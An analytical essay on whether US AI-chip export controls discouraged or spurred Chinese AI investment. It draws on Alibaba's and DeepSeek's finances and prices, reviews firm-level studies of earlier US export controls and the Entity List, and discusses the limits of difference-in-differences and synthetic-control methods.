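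The slump reduces local governments' income because they rely on selling land to developers. That leaves them less to spend on subsidised electricity and cheap sites for data centres. But officials whose districts can no longer grow by building flats may be keener on data centres, so the slump could help or hurt AI.

Venture funding seems to have changed more than the controls did. In January 2025 Lee complained that it was hard for start-ups to raise money. By mid-2026 SiliconFlow, a company that runs other developers' models for customers, had raised more than 2 billion yuan in one round, and DeepSeek had raised 50 billion. US rules had loosened little in between, and Chinese consumers were still not spending. The most likely cause is that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and the later growth in demand for tokens persuaded investors that Chinese AI could make money. If so, funds were short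 in 2024 because investors doubted the business, and the controls may have deepened those doubts but did not create them.

### Alibaba's accounts

Alibaba faced weak retail sales, a costly price war over fast delivery and the demands of a large AI programme at the same time. In the quarter that ended in December 2025, its e-commerce revenue grew by only 1 per cent, partly because of weak consumer spending, and its net profit fell by 66 per cent, according to the Czech site Patria.cz. In the quarter to June 2026, its profit fell by about 75 per cent.

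AI spending caused much of these falls in Alibaba's profits, although they look like effects of the weak economy. Patria.cz attributes the December fall mainly to investment, most of it in AI, and Reuters says the same of the June fall. It would therefore be a mistake to read the weak profits as a reason for Alibaba's AI effort to shrink.

Alibaba reported that the money it collects from merchants fell 5 per cent in the September 2026 quarter from a year earlier. Without a change in accounting, under which it began to deduct certain payments to merchants from this figure, the amount would have risen 1 per cent, so retail was stagnant. AI and cloud revenue rose 53 per cent over the same period.

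Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell by 12.6 billion yuan from a year earlier, from minus 21.8 billion to minus 34.5 billion. Its operations brought in 5.6 billion more, so the whole drop came from capital expenditure, which rose by about 18.2 billion. Smaller losses on fast delivery helped pay for that increase. The weak economy may have kept Alibaba's operations from earning more, but it did not stop the company from raising its capital expenditure.

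Alibaba's capital expenditure fell by nearly a fifth between the June and September quarters of 2025, and an observer could have mistaken an effect of the delivery price war for an effect of the chip conflict. Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 at the time, but Alibaba was also losing heavily on deliveries. Its operating profit before certain costs was only 9 billion yuan in the September quarter, compared with 32.6 billion a year later. Either the official pressure or the delivery losses would have been enough to explain a fall of that size, as would a late shipment of servers.

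In August 2026 Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares and said it would spend all the net proceeds on AI, including chips, infrastructure and models. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba plans $10 billion Hong Kong share placement to fund AI spending* (2026) reports that Alibaba enlarged the sale because investors wanted more shares than it had offered. Orders came to $28 billion, according to The Business Times, but the share price fell about 9 per cent.

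Alibaba's share sale is evidence against discouragement, since a company that had lowered its aims would be unlikely to dilute its shareholders to pay for more AI. It also suggests that in August Alibaba still expected to find something to buy. But it is poor evidence of escalation in response to the controls. In 2026 Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion by selling shares and Intel raised $20 billion, though the US was not restricting either company's access to chips.

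Alibaba was not running out of money either. At the end of September it held 488 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments. It had used 79 billion in the previous six months, a rate at which the reserve would last about three years, leaving aside its debts. Alibaba therefore had enough cash to keep spending when Wu spoke in November of lowering its spending plans, though investors' patience may have been a limit. Tencent faced the same consumers and the same US rules but expected no real fall in its spending before 2028. Whether the economy or the controls made Alibaba cautious, the explanation must also include something specific to Alibaba, such as its heavier use of Nvidia chips abroad.

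### When a weak economy sends money into AI

Poor prospects in a company's other businesses can make AI more attractive. Reuters notes that AI has become Alibaba's biggest source of revenue growth while e-commerce stagnates. The company has spent two years selling non-core businesses, including its games unit in August 2026. If Chinese shoppers had been spending freely, Alibaba might have put more money into shops and deliveries. Its investment in AI may therefore partly reflect a retailer's search for growth rather than determination to catch up with American developers.

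A government that needs a new source of growth to replace property also has a motive to support AI and chips whatever Washington does, and China's chip funds were part of older plans. City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding* reports that the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund joined DeepSeek's 50 billion yuan round, alongside Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek later revived its suspended second round, seeking another 50 billion yuan.

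Liang sees limits to state support. "The government won’t give me a single cent", he told investors, according to an unofficial transcript that Momentum Works (2026) translated and Liang has not confirmed. Since a state fund was among DeepSeek's backers, he seems to have meant that the company could not expect to rely on grants. The fund's money is also a weaker sign of political will than a subsidy of the same size, because an investor expects a return.

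If a slump can increase AI spending through this channel, then a rise in spending during a slump doesn't show that something else, such as the controls, caused it. Many people would assume it does, because they would expect a slump to reduce spending.

### Matching events to US rule dates

If the controls caused these changes, the changes should come soon after the rules. Mostly they do not.

| Event in China | Last US change before it | Other causes at the time |
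|---|---|---|
| Price cuts, May 2024 | Tighter chip rules, in force November 2023 | DeepSeek's cheaper model; slower cloud growth |
| 01.AI's exit, December 2024 | Controls on tools and memory, two weeks earlier | Price war; trouble raising money |
| Price rises, February to April 2026 | Permission for the H200, January 2026 | AI agents; expensive memory and servers |
| DeepSeek's price cut, May 2026 | The same | High use of its chips, which lowers the cost per token |
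| DeepSeek's price rise, August 2026 | The same | Demand above capacity |

Only 01.AI's exit came soon after a tightening of the rules, and the timing is almost certainly a coincidence. Lee said the company had been planning the change for months and talking with Alibaba for some time. The new rules covered chipmaking tools and memory, and would have taken much longer than two weeks to affect a company that rented its computing power. The exit also came before DeepSeek released its R1 model, so excitement over R1 cannot have caused it either.

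The price rises of early 2026 came just after Washington had loosened its rules, but the looser rules had brought in few chips because Beijing was blocking most H200s at that point. A shortage can also build up slowly. A company may lose access to new chips in one year and run out of spare capacity only two years later, when its customers have multiplied. The timing is therefore evidence against the controls as the immediate trigger of these changes, but they may still have made the shortage worse.

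### Comparing companies and countries

American cloud companies offer a partial test because they faced the same boom without the controls. Amazon's cloud business and Google Cloud raised their prices for AI services in 2026 before the Chinese companies did, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai (2026). So the controls cannot explain the whole Chinese increase. At most they explain why it was larger than the American increase, and measuring that difference would require prices for the same services in both countries.

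In August, AI prices rose in China and fell in the United States. DeepSeek more than quadrupled its peak prices, while OpenAI cut one model's price by 80 per cent and another's by 20 per cent, and Anthropic cancelled a planned rise, Global Times reports. A shortage of chips in China but not in the United States would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary competition, so we cannot tell from these price changes which country is short of chips. DeepSeek was charging so little that it had room to raise its prices, and American developers were losing customers to cheaper Chinese models. Even after the rise, DeepSeek charged $3.96 at peak hours for what cost $25 from Anthropic's Opus 5.

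Total spending allows another rough comparison. Capital Group, an investment company, estimates that five big American companies had spent $791 billion on AI by the end of July 2026, compared with $118 billion for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Reuters attributes part of the difference to the controls. But Ngai and Leung estimate that China's software market is a quarter the size of America's, which by itself would suggest Chinese spending of about $198 billion. Capital Group's figure is 60 per cent of that, which would leave a gap of $80 billion to be explained by the controls, low prices and the weak economy together. Part of that gap would disappear if we allowed for American companies' larger sales abroad.

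Comparing Chinese developers by their dependence on Nvidia has produced mixed results so far. DeepSeek relied less than some of its rivals on data centres abroad, yet it raised its prices more sharply than almost anyone, probably because of its popularity. A platform for developers reported that DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed 8 trillion tokens on 1 August, 5 trillion of them for users who paid nothing, according to City News Service.

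Fast delivery is a useful comparison because it needs no advanced chips but depends on the same shoppers. It also had a price war, in which Alibaba lost heavily in 2025 and less in 2026. This supports the view that Chinese technology companies would have had an AI price war even without export controls. It does not show how much they would have spent on AI, because delivery companies are not trying to catch up with more advanced foreign rivals and do not need a new generation of equipment every year.

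The remote-access rule of November 2026 will allow a clearer test based on prices. If the rule causes a real shortage of computing power, Chinese models should become more expensive relative to American ones during 2027, with the largest increases at developers such as Moonshot that rented chips abroad. If prices rise equally in both countries, the cause is more likely to be demand or the cost of memory.

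Company exits will be harder to interpret. According to the leaked transcript, Liang told investors in the spring of 2026, months before the rule, that far too many Chinese companies were building models, that some would stop when profits disappointed them, and that three or four would remain in serious competition. If several Chinese developers give up large models in 2027, supporters of the controls will be able to cite the exits as evidence, but Liang had predicted such exits without the new rule.

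## What firm-level studies of earlier controls found

Economists have measured the effects of earlier US controls by comparing Chinese firms affected by a control with similar unaffected firms. One team studied a 2007 rule on goods with military uses, and several others have studied the Entity List. Their results conflict. One study found that research spending rose by half, another found no change in research spending, and a third found that patents fell by a tenth.

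### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Huawei's research budget grew from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022, according to annual report figures cited in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025). The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. The budget's growth slowed from about 19 per cent a year before 2018 to 12 per cent a year afterwards, although the increase in the total looks like escalation. At the earlier pace, the budget would have reached about 206 billion yuan in 2022.

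A firm's own past is therefore a poor guide to what it would have done without a control, so difference-in-differences uses other firms instead. Suppose that firms hit by a control raise their average research spending from 100 to 160, while similar firms that escaped it go from 100 to 130. The method assumes that the first group would also have gained 30 without the control, and attributes the other 30 to the control:

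effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the comparison group).

The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the control, though they can start at different levels. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. The control must also not affect the comparison group. If it made those firms spend more too, the subtraction would remove part of the effect.

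### The 2007 ban on 59 products

In July 2006 BIS proposed new controls on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 customs categories. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 of them, leaving 59 in the final rule of June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in any of the 59 categories with firms that had imported only from the 18 dropped categories.

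This comparison is the cleanest in the literature because American officials initially wanted to control both sets of products, so their importers should be fairly alike. The two groups' research and patenting also moved in parallel before 2007. However, BIS chose which products to drop partly by their military usefulness. If Beijing was already backing technologies with military uses, importers of the 59 products might have done more research even without the controls.

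The rule required a licence only when the exporter knew, or should have known, that a product was for military use. Many exporters avoided any sale that might be risky, much as Nvidia's distributors did in November 2026. The affected firms' imports of the controlled products fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent overall, so imports from other countries replaced only part of the loss.

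Research spending at these firms rose by 49.1 per cent relative to the comparison group, patent applications by 41.3 per cent and the number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. Patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 per cent and other patents by 41.6 per cent, which suggests the firms were changing their products and methods as well as copying what they had lost access to. Their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent, so they may have paid for some of the research by investing less in equipment.

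The figure of 49.1 per cent is inexact because it depends on the currency unit used to measure research spending. About two thirds of the firms had reported no research spending before 2007, and a rise from zero cannot be expressed as a percentage. Liu and colleagues therefore used a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. With this function, a firm's first spending on research counts as a bigger jump when the unit is smaller. A unit a thousand times smaller would have turned the same data into a rise of about 90 per cent. The share of firms doing any research is a safer measure. It had been 32 per cent and rose by 3.6 percentage points more than in the comparison group.

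When the researchers paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error for spending runs from a fall of about 20 per cent to a rise of about 50 per cent, so the result is consistent with both the original estimate and no effect.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled products reacted more narrowly. Their patents related to those products rose by 361 per cent, while their other patents and research spending did not change significantly. The percentage is large because the suppliers started with few related patents, going from roughly two a year per 100 firms to about nine.

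The supplier data also have a selection problem. Tax records of who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so the researchers assumed that a firm's suppliers in 2014 had also supplied it before the rule. But a supplier that developed a good substitute after 2007 was more likely to be selling to these importers in 2014 than one that had tried and failed. The sample may therefore overrepresent suppliers that succeeded.

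Private firms account for the overall response. State-owned firms showed no clear change, but they supplied fewer than 1,000 of the more than 70,000 yearly observations, too few to tell whether they responded. The result for private firms still supports the argument that a ban changes what companies do as well as what Beijing plans.

### What happened to companies on the Entity List

The US government usually refuses licences for sales to companies on the Entity List. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) matched 182 such companies to international patent records. They compared those that were added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with other Chinese companies in the same sectors that had similar patent histories.

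Patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent after a company was added to the list, and by 14.0 per cent when weighted by later citations. The companies were therefore filing fewer patents, and those they filed were cited less on average. A method that accounts for companies being added at different dates gives a larger fall of about 24 per cent.

Companies that had worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. Their patents fell by about 19 per cent, while the other companies on the list filed more than before. Companies that already had the most patents were hardly affected. This looks like constraint, since the companies that suffered had lost knowledge they could not quickly replace.

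But another American policy could have contributed. The US Justice Department began the China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute suspected economic espionage, and Chinese scientists with American co-authors published less afterwards. The regression that Cao and colleagues describe has no separate term for companies that had American partners but were not on the Entity List. If patents fell at all companies with American partners, the estimated effect of the list could wrongly include that fall.

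The effects also spread to other companies. Patents fell slightly among Chinese companies working in the same fields as those on the list, and in fields that build on the sanctioned ones. They rose modestly in "upstream" fields, meaning fields whose patents the sanctioned fields cite, not fields that sell to them. The paper's conclusion places this rise downstream, but its results show it upstream.

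Hayakawa and Yang studied research spending by manufacturing and technology companies traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen. They matched companies on the Entity List with others of similar productivity, ownership and subsidies, and found no significant change in spending. For all the Entity List companies together, their estimates make a rise of more than about 20 per cent unlikely. For the few whose licence applications the United States considers case by case, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a much larger rise. The later journal version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

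Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) studied the same stock markets and found the opposite in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, which they call very preliminary. Companies on the Entity List increased their research spending by 195 million to 248 million yuan a year and filed more patents. So did companies that were not on the list but imported the same American goods.

In the paper's detailed results, suppliers of companies on the Entity List kept their research spending about the same and their patenting weakened, although research staff made up a larger share of their employees. The paper's summary reports that these suppliers increased both research spending and patents, but the detailed results show those increases at other companies in the suppliers' industries. Investors did expect the suppliers to benefit, since the suppliers' shares rose by about 3.5 per cent in the days around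 each announcement, while those of American suppliers fell by 2.7 per cent.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from the American research organisation MITRE, measured how being added to the Entity List affected companies' finances. On average, listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, but had no significant effect on solvency.

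| Study | Comparison | Sample | Period | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of 59 controlled products against importers of 18 dropped from the draft | 10,382 firms | 2000–2013 | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, suppliers | Chinese makers of the controlled products against makers of the dropped ones | 1,998 suppliers | 2000–2013 | Related patents up 361%, no significant change in research spending |
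| Cao and colleagues | Entity List companies against others with similar patent histories | 182 companies matched, fewer in the main estimate | 2006–2021 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List companies against similar ones | Shanghai and Shenzhen stock markets, 15,653 yearly observations | 2015–2022 | No significant change in research spending |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List companies against others | Chinese stock markets, 60 companies on the Entity List | Up to 2023 | Research spending up 195–248 million yuan, more patents |
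| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List companies against others | Public and private companies | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment 33%, assets 36% |

### Why the results differ

The 2007 rule and the Entity List put different pressures on companies. When the United States bans a product, every importer in China needs a substitute, so any company that can make one gains many customers. When it puts one company on the Entity List, that company loses access to a wide range of American technology, but its Chinese rivals can keep buying. A company that loses more than half its revenue also has less money for research. The product ban could plausibly have encouraged innovation while the Entity List discouraged it.

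That cannot explain why two studies of the Entity List disagree about research spending. A more likely reason is that Liu, Ruan and Zheng measured the change in yuan, while Hayakawa and Yang measured it in proportion to earlier spending. In Liu, Ruan and Zheng's study, companies on the list spent an average of 684 million yuan a year on research and the others spent 199 million. If both groups had increased their spending by 40 per cent, the gap between them would have widened by 194 million yuan, almost exactly the lower estimate, even if the Entity List had no effect. Their method adjusts for some differences between companies, so this may account for only part of the result, but the proportional measure is more convincing.

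The ratio of research spending to assets can also mislead, because it rises if assets fall and spending stays the same. A company that spends 5 yuan on research for every 100 yuan of assets will show a ratio of 5.3 per cent if its assets fall to 94 yuan. Hayakawa and Yang describe three earlier studies, by Anwar, Shen and Hu and their respective colleagues, that found companies on the Entity List doing more research relative to their assets or filing more patents. In Hayakawa and Yang's own data, assets fell by about 6 per cent in the year a company was added to the list, though this fall disappeared in a robustness check.

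The comparison group could also explain the lack of any change in research spending. Chinese companies outside the Entity List may have feared being added to it. If they increased research by 20 per cent as a precaution, and companies on the list did the same, difference-in-differences would show no effect. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge this possibility, and the increase that Liu, Ruan and Zheng found among importers of the same American goods makes it plausible. The World Bank estimate for patents, by contrast, may understate the harm, because patents also fell at unlisted companies in the sanctioned fields.

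The World Bank result and the finding of unchanged research spending could both be right, because spending measures effort and patents measure results. Companies on the Entity List may have spent as much as before but got fewer patents, which would suggest that the controls constrained them. Patents may also have fallen because companies stopped filing in countries where they could no longer sell. The two studies cover different companies and years, though, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

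Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to companies on the Entity List rose by roughly a quarter, mainly for those whose licence applications the United States normally refused. Companies with a better chance of a licence built up their inventories instead. Without the subsidies, research spending might have fallen, which would mean that government money made up for weaker effort by the companies.

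The extra subsidies look too small to be the whole explanation. Averages in the data imply that a typical company spent about 85 million yuan a year on research and received about 16 million in subsidies, if the study records subsidies in thousands of yuan, as it appears to. Raising subsidies by a quarter would add 4 million yuan, or 5 per cent of the research budget. Companies on the Entity List tend to be larger and receive more, but subsidies would need to be a much bigger share of their budgets to hide a large fall in research.

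Companies can also inflate patent counts by filing patents on inventions of little worth, either to qualify for public money or to satisfy officials who count patents. Hayakawa and Yang cite research showing that Chinese telecoms and computer companies were especially likely to file patents for strategic reasons between 2007 and 2011, just after the product ban. Difference-in-differences removes this problem if all companies inflate their counts equally, but not if officials wanted more patents in the technologies that Washington had just banned.

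Liu and colleagues counted utility models, a lesser kind of Chinese patent, along with full invention patents. They found that invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose after 2007, so padding probably does not explain the whole increase. Cao and colleagues left out utility models and took account of citations, which makes their figures harder to inflate. Research spending can also be inflated, since a company can relabel ordinary costs as research.

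The studies also disagree about whether sanctioned companies shrank. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in income, whereas Albertson and colleagues found that revenue fell by more than half. Hayakawa and Yang looked mainly at the first year and at companies large enough to be publicly traded. They also counted every company in a corporate group as sanctioned even if the Entity List named only one of them, which would dilute any loss. Albertson and colleagues could not see whether companies moved business into new firms that were not on the list, so some of the lost revenue may have stayed in China under another name.

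### How far the results carry over to AI chips

AI chips are much harder to replace than most of the products in the 2007 rule. That rule covered lathes, portable computers, X-ray tubes, electric lamps and instruments for testing semiconductor wafers, among other products, but no customs category for chips. Importers could still buy some of these products from other countries, whereas the AI chip rules also cover many foreign-made chips and chipmaking tools. Chinese firms may increase their research as much as they did after 2007 and still achieve much less.

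A product that is hard to replace can still provoke a strong response. Albertson and colleagues describe work by Laura Alfaro and others, which found that after China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, industries outside China that depended on these metals innovated and exported more. This is evidence that restricting a critical input can spur the countries that lose it. However, those countries included the world's most technologically advanced, so they had a better chance of finding alternatives than China has with AI chips.

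The 2007 results also describe individual firms, and adding them up can exaggerate the effect on a whole country. Suppose 100 inventors work for affected firms and 100 for other firms, and after a ban the affected firms hire 15 inventors from the others. A difference-in-differences estimate would be a rise of 30, because the affected firms gained 15 and the others lost 15, but China would have no more inventors than before. The AI chip rules apply to the whole country, which makes this problem worse and is also why nobody has produced such an estimate for them. Every Chinese developer and chip designer needs scarce engineers at the same time, and they cannot all hire them from one another.

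Beijing's response could push the national effect in the other direction. The growth in research after 2007 came from private firms, but the government now requires new chip plants to buy Chinese equipment and puts large sums into the industry. A comparison between firms would miss any support that reached all of them equally. So these studies don't show whether the national increase in effort is larger or smaller than the 2007 estimates imply.

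The direction of the 2007 response is more useful than its size. Domestic suppliers concentrated their patents on the banned products, which fits the view that controls make China try harder to produce what it can no longer buy. The importers' broader research resembles what DeepSeek did when it designed its models around weaker chips. Neither result shows that a ban makes companies more ambitious in the race the controls are meant to slow, because a firm that spends more on research to work around a missing machine may only be trying to get back to where it was.

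The Entity List studies apply more directly to AI companies on the list, such as the chip designer Cambricon. The chip rules may bring such a company customers who can't get Nvidia's products, while the Entity List makes it harder for the company to obtain the American technology it needs to serve them. An average across all listed companies, many of which have nothing to do with AI, is weak evidence of which effect is stronger for a chip designer.

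None of these studies found a significant fall in research spending, which is some evidence against discouragement. But most of the companies were not competing for a single prize at the frontier, where a laggard has the most reason to give up. The studies of the Entity List also cover only a few years after most companies were added to it, and Hayakawa and Yang followed companies for only one year after the year of listing. The response to the 2007 rule grew and was still visible six years later. On that timetable, much of the response to the 2022 chip controls would take until 2028 to appear, and research prompted by the remote-access rule of November 2026 has barely begun.

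## The missing comparison with a China free of controls

The firm-level studies could compare affected companies with unaffected ones because earlier US rules applied to only some Chinese companies. But the AI chip export controls cover all of China. To measure how they changed the country's effort, a researcher would need a second China with the same companies, plans and customers, but free to buy any chip it wanted. Since none exists, every estimate of the national effect relies on a substitute.

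### Eight weeks before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the first controls. It set off a boom in AI spending in many countries, and would have done so in China with or without the controls. The change in Chinese spending since then is therefore a sum:

change = effect of the boom + effect of the controls + effect of everything else.

Only the total is visible, so the same rise could come from a modest boom that the controls strengthened or a larger one that they weakened.

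The boom also changed how much the controls mattered. In mid-2022, only five companies in China owned at least 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to CSIS, so a ban on large purchases would have affected few buyers. Once many companies wanted to train large models, the same ban affected far more of them. The effect of the controls therefore changes over time, and a good estimate for 2023 could be badly wrong for 2026.

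Chinese companies may also have reacted before the October 2022 controls, since Washington had already restricted ZTE and Huawei. Abadie (2021), a guide to comparing a single affected country or region with others, advises researchers to move the start of the policy period back when people may have anticipated the policy. For China that would mean starting in 2018, and the estimate would combine the effects of all American restrictions since then.

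### A weighted mix of other countries

Synthetic control is a common method when a policy affects only one country. The researcher averages other countries, weighted so that the result closely follows the affected country before the policy. After the policy begins, the average serves as an estimate of what would have happened without it. In a well-known case, researchers estimated the cost of German reunification by comparing West Germany with a mix of 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent the Netherlands.

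No mix of other countries makes a good stand-in for Chinese AI. The United States is the only other country with a comparable group of developers, but it is China's rival and the controls affect it too. Some other countries have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. Malaysia has needed fewer licences for most of the period, but part of its data-centre boom comes from Chinese companies that could not get chips at home. A synthetic China that gave Malaysia a lot of weight would therefore show too much spending, which would hide any escalation in the real China. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that the error from such spillovers can be especially large when they affect the countries with the most weight.

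Another problem is that the synthetic China can never rise by more than the comparison country with the largest rise, because the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Suppose the AI boom alone would have raised spending by 50 points in China but by at most 30 points in any comparison country. The synthetic China would then rise by 30 points at most. Even at that maximum, the method would show 20 points of escalation if the controls had no effect, and no effect if they had reduced China's rise by 20 points.

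The same thing happened in research on sanctions against Iran. Spruk (2026), in *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks*, studied the sanctions of 2012, which came two years before the world oil price fell by more than half. Oil income had averaged 23 per cent of Iran's GDP, against 17 per cent in the most oil-dependent of the 19 comparison countries. The synthetic Iran followed the real one very closely until 2012, but it depended far less on oil. Standard estimates put the loss from sanctions at 12 per cent of GDP per person in 2012–15 and a lasting 8 per cent afterwards. The 12 per cent loss remained after every adjustment for oil, but the lasting loss disappeared.

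The close match before 2012 gave no warning, because oil prices and incomes had been rising together in most emerging economies. The earlier years are even less informative for AI, because hardly anyone was spending heavily on language models before 2022. A country's past spending therefore can't show how strongly it would have responded to ChatGPT. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) cautions that a closer match before the policy does not show which version of the method is right.

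Iran had been under sanctions for two years when the oil price fell, but China had been under controls for less than eight weeks when ChatGPT was released. Spruk proposes a correction that estimates how spending or income varies with exposure to the shock, but it needs some comparison countries that are more exposed than the affected country and some that are less exposed. The United States is probably the only country more exposed to the AI boom than China.

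Even a reasonable mix of comparison countries would give a weak statistical test. Researchers usually repeat the calculation for each comparison country, as if the controls had been imposed there, and check whether the estimate for China is unusually large. If only nine countries have AI industries worth comparing, China can at best rank first out of ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

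### American spending as a yardstick

American companies went through the same boom without losing access to chips, so their spending gives some idea of what Chinese companies might have spent. But any estimate depends heavily on where China would have stood in AI without the controls. CSIS thought in 2025 that China might "already be ahead" if the controls had not been imposed, partly because its leading companies had been spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls. CSIS gave no figures for that spending.

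Capital Group's estimates of AI spending imply a Chinese shortfall of $80 billion if Chinese companies would otherwise have spent a quarter as much as American ones, and $673 billion if they would have spent as much. The shortfall therefore varies more than eightfold depending on that assumption, and neither figure separates the effect of the controls from the effects of the weak economy or low prices.

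The comparison also counts some chips twice. CSIS explains that Nvidia could sell every chip it could get made, so the chips China could not buy went to other customers, overwhelmingly in the United States. Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips and, without controls, would have sold 80 to American companies and 20 to Chinese ones. With controls, it sells 95 and 5. China has lost 15 chips, but the gap between the countries has grown by 30, from 60 to 90. A researcher who assumes the controls did not affect American purchases would estimate China's loss at 30 chips, twice the actual number.

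The growth in American spending is therefore most useful as a ceiling on how much Chinese spending would have grown without controls. Chinese companies have poorer customers and charge lower prices, so they probably would not have increased their spending by a larger percentage than American companies did. However, spending that starts from a low level can grow quickly as companies catch up, so even this ceiling is an assumption.

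### Chinese fields that need no advanced chips

Comparing AI with another Chinese industry, such as batteries, removes some of these difficulties, because both share the same government, weak economy and consumers. But they also draw on the same engineers and investors, so a control on one can change the other.

Suppose chip design and battery research each start with 100 units of effort, and each would have grown to 120 without the controls. The controls lead to 10 units of new effort in chip design, and another 15 units, in the form of engineers and money, move there from battery research.

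| | Before | Later, without controls | Later, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design (controlled) | 100 | 120 | 145 |
| Battery research (uncontrolled) | 100 | 120 | 105 |
| Both | 200 | 240 | 250 |

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the rise of 5 in batteries from the rise of 45 in chip design, giving an effect of 40. The true effect is 25 on chip design and only 10 on the two industries together. If the controls had created no new effort and only moved the 15 units from batteries to chip design, the estimate would still be 30.

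The estimate is too high because the method subtracts whatever happens to the comparison group, including any harm the policy did to it. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) shows that the error always has the opposite sign to the spillover. If Beijing had responded to the controls by subsidising research of every kind, batteries would have gained too, and the estimate would have been too low.

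Researchers can sometimes correct for this with another group that the policy did not reach. In *Three's a crowd*, De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026) studied tax credits for certain industries around the ports of Campania in Italy. The credits raised employment by about 6.8 per cent in firms that qualified and by 3.8 per cent in other local industries. The usual method of comparing the two groups understated the benefit because both had gained. The researchers separated the two effects using similar firms in Sicily, where the policy did not apply. The chip controls cover every region of China, so none can serve as that kind of comparison.

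Jin and colleagues' study of software copying uses American developers as the comparison. It takes the difference between the Chinese and American changes in copying of language-model projects, then subtracts the same difference for other software. If Chinese programmers switched from other software to language models after a US announcement, the subtraction would exaggerate the rise, as it did in the battery example.

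The study avoids the ChatGPT problem for the October 2022 rules because it covers only the five weeks around each announcement. But one of its four events is the CHIPS and Science Act, an American subsidy law rather than a ban on chip sales to China. The researchers also inferred each developer's country from the time of day. They counted 18 of the 24 hours as Chinese, so their Chinese group almost certainly includes many Europeans.

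Tariffs make comparisons between Chinese industries harder still. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that when US tariffs on a Chinese firm rose by 10 percentage points, its research spending fell by 9.5 per cent and its patent applications by 10.9 per cent. Rechargeable batteries had one of the largest tariff increases, 45 points between 2017 and the following four years. If battery makers cut their research because of tariffs, chip designers would appear to have escalated by comparison. A better comparison industry would have escaped the tariffs too, and would employ few people who could design chips.

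### Companies with stockpiles and companies without

A company that bought many chips before October 2022 partly escaped the controls at first. The main example is High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent. If the controls discourage developers, those without a stockpile should have lowered their aims more than those with one.

However, companies did not end up with stockpiles at random. High-Flyer bought chips because its founder already wanted to run larger experiments and had the money to do so. DeepSeek's later ambition may have the same causes as the stockpile. If so, comparing it with a developer that never bought chips would measure a difference in character or wealth that existed before the controls. The group with large stockpiles also includes only five companies, and the four besides High-Flyer were big technology companies with cloud businesses.

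The protection did not last, either. According to CSIS, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. If so, only a sixth of their chips were A100s, the type they had stockpiled before the controls, and within about two years DeepSeek depended mostly on chips bought under the rules or by evading them.

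A comparison of this kind could still show whether a shortage of chips makes a developer less ambitious, but not what the controls did to China, because they apply to both groups. If the controls led Beijing to support every developer, or made every founder more determined, that effect would cancel out.

### When Washington changed its mind

Changes in the rules also allow a comparison between China under one set of rules and China under another a few months later. Economists call such a change a natural experiment if it comes from outside and the people affected could not prepare for it, and the American reversals only partly meet those conditions.

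Nvidia could legally sell its H800 to China until October 2023, so the controls were much milder in their first year than afterwards. CSIS reports that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023, though this includes some chips that are little used for AI. During that period there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling. By early 2024, after the H800 ban, smugglers were bringing banned H100s into China on a large scale. Journalists later interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of sales to China worth more than $100 million.

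The growth of smuggling suggests that Chinese buyers still wanted chips after the ban, as expected under both constraint and escalation. But it is not a measure of how much their demand changed, because the AI boom was also growing. It is also unclear how much the H800's slower links had held them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. If that were true of the H800, a smuggled H100 should have been worth at least twice its price, and smuggling should have been common in 2023. Liang may have exaggerated, or H100s may have been too scarce everywhere for smugglers to obtain many.

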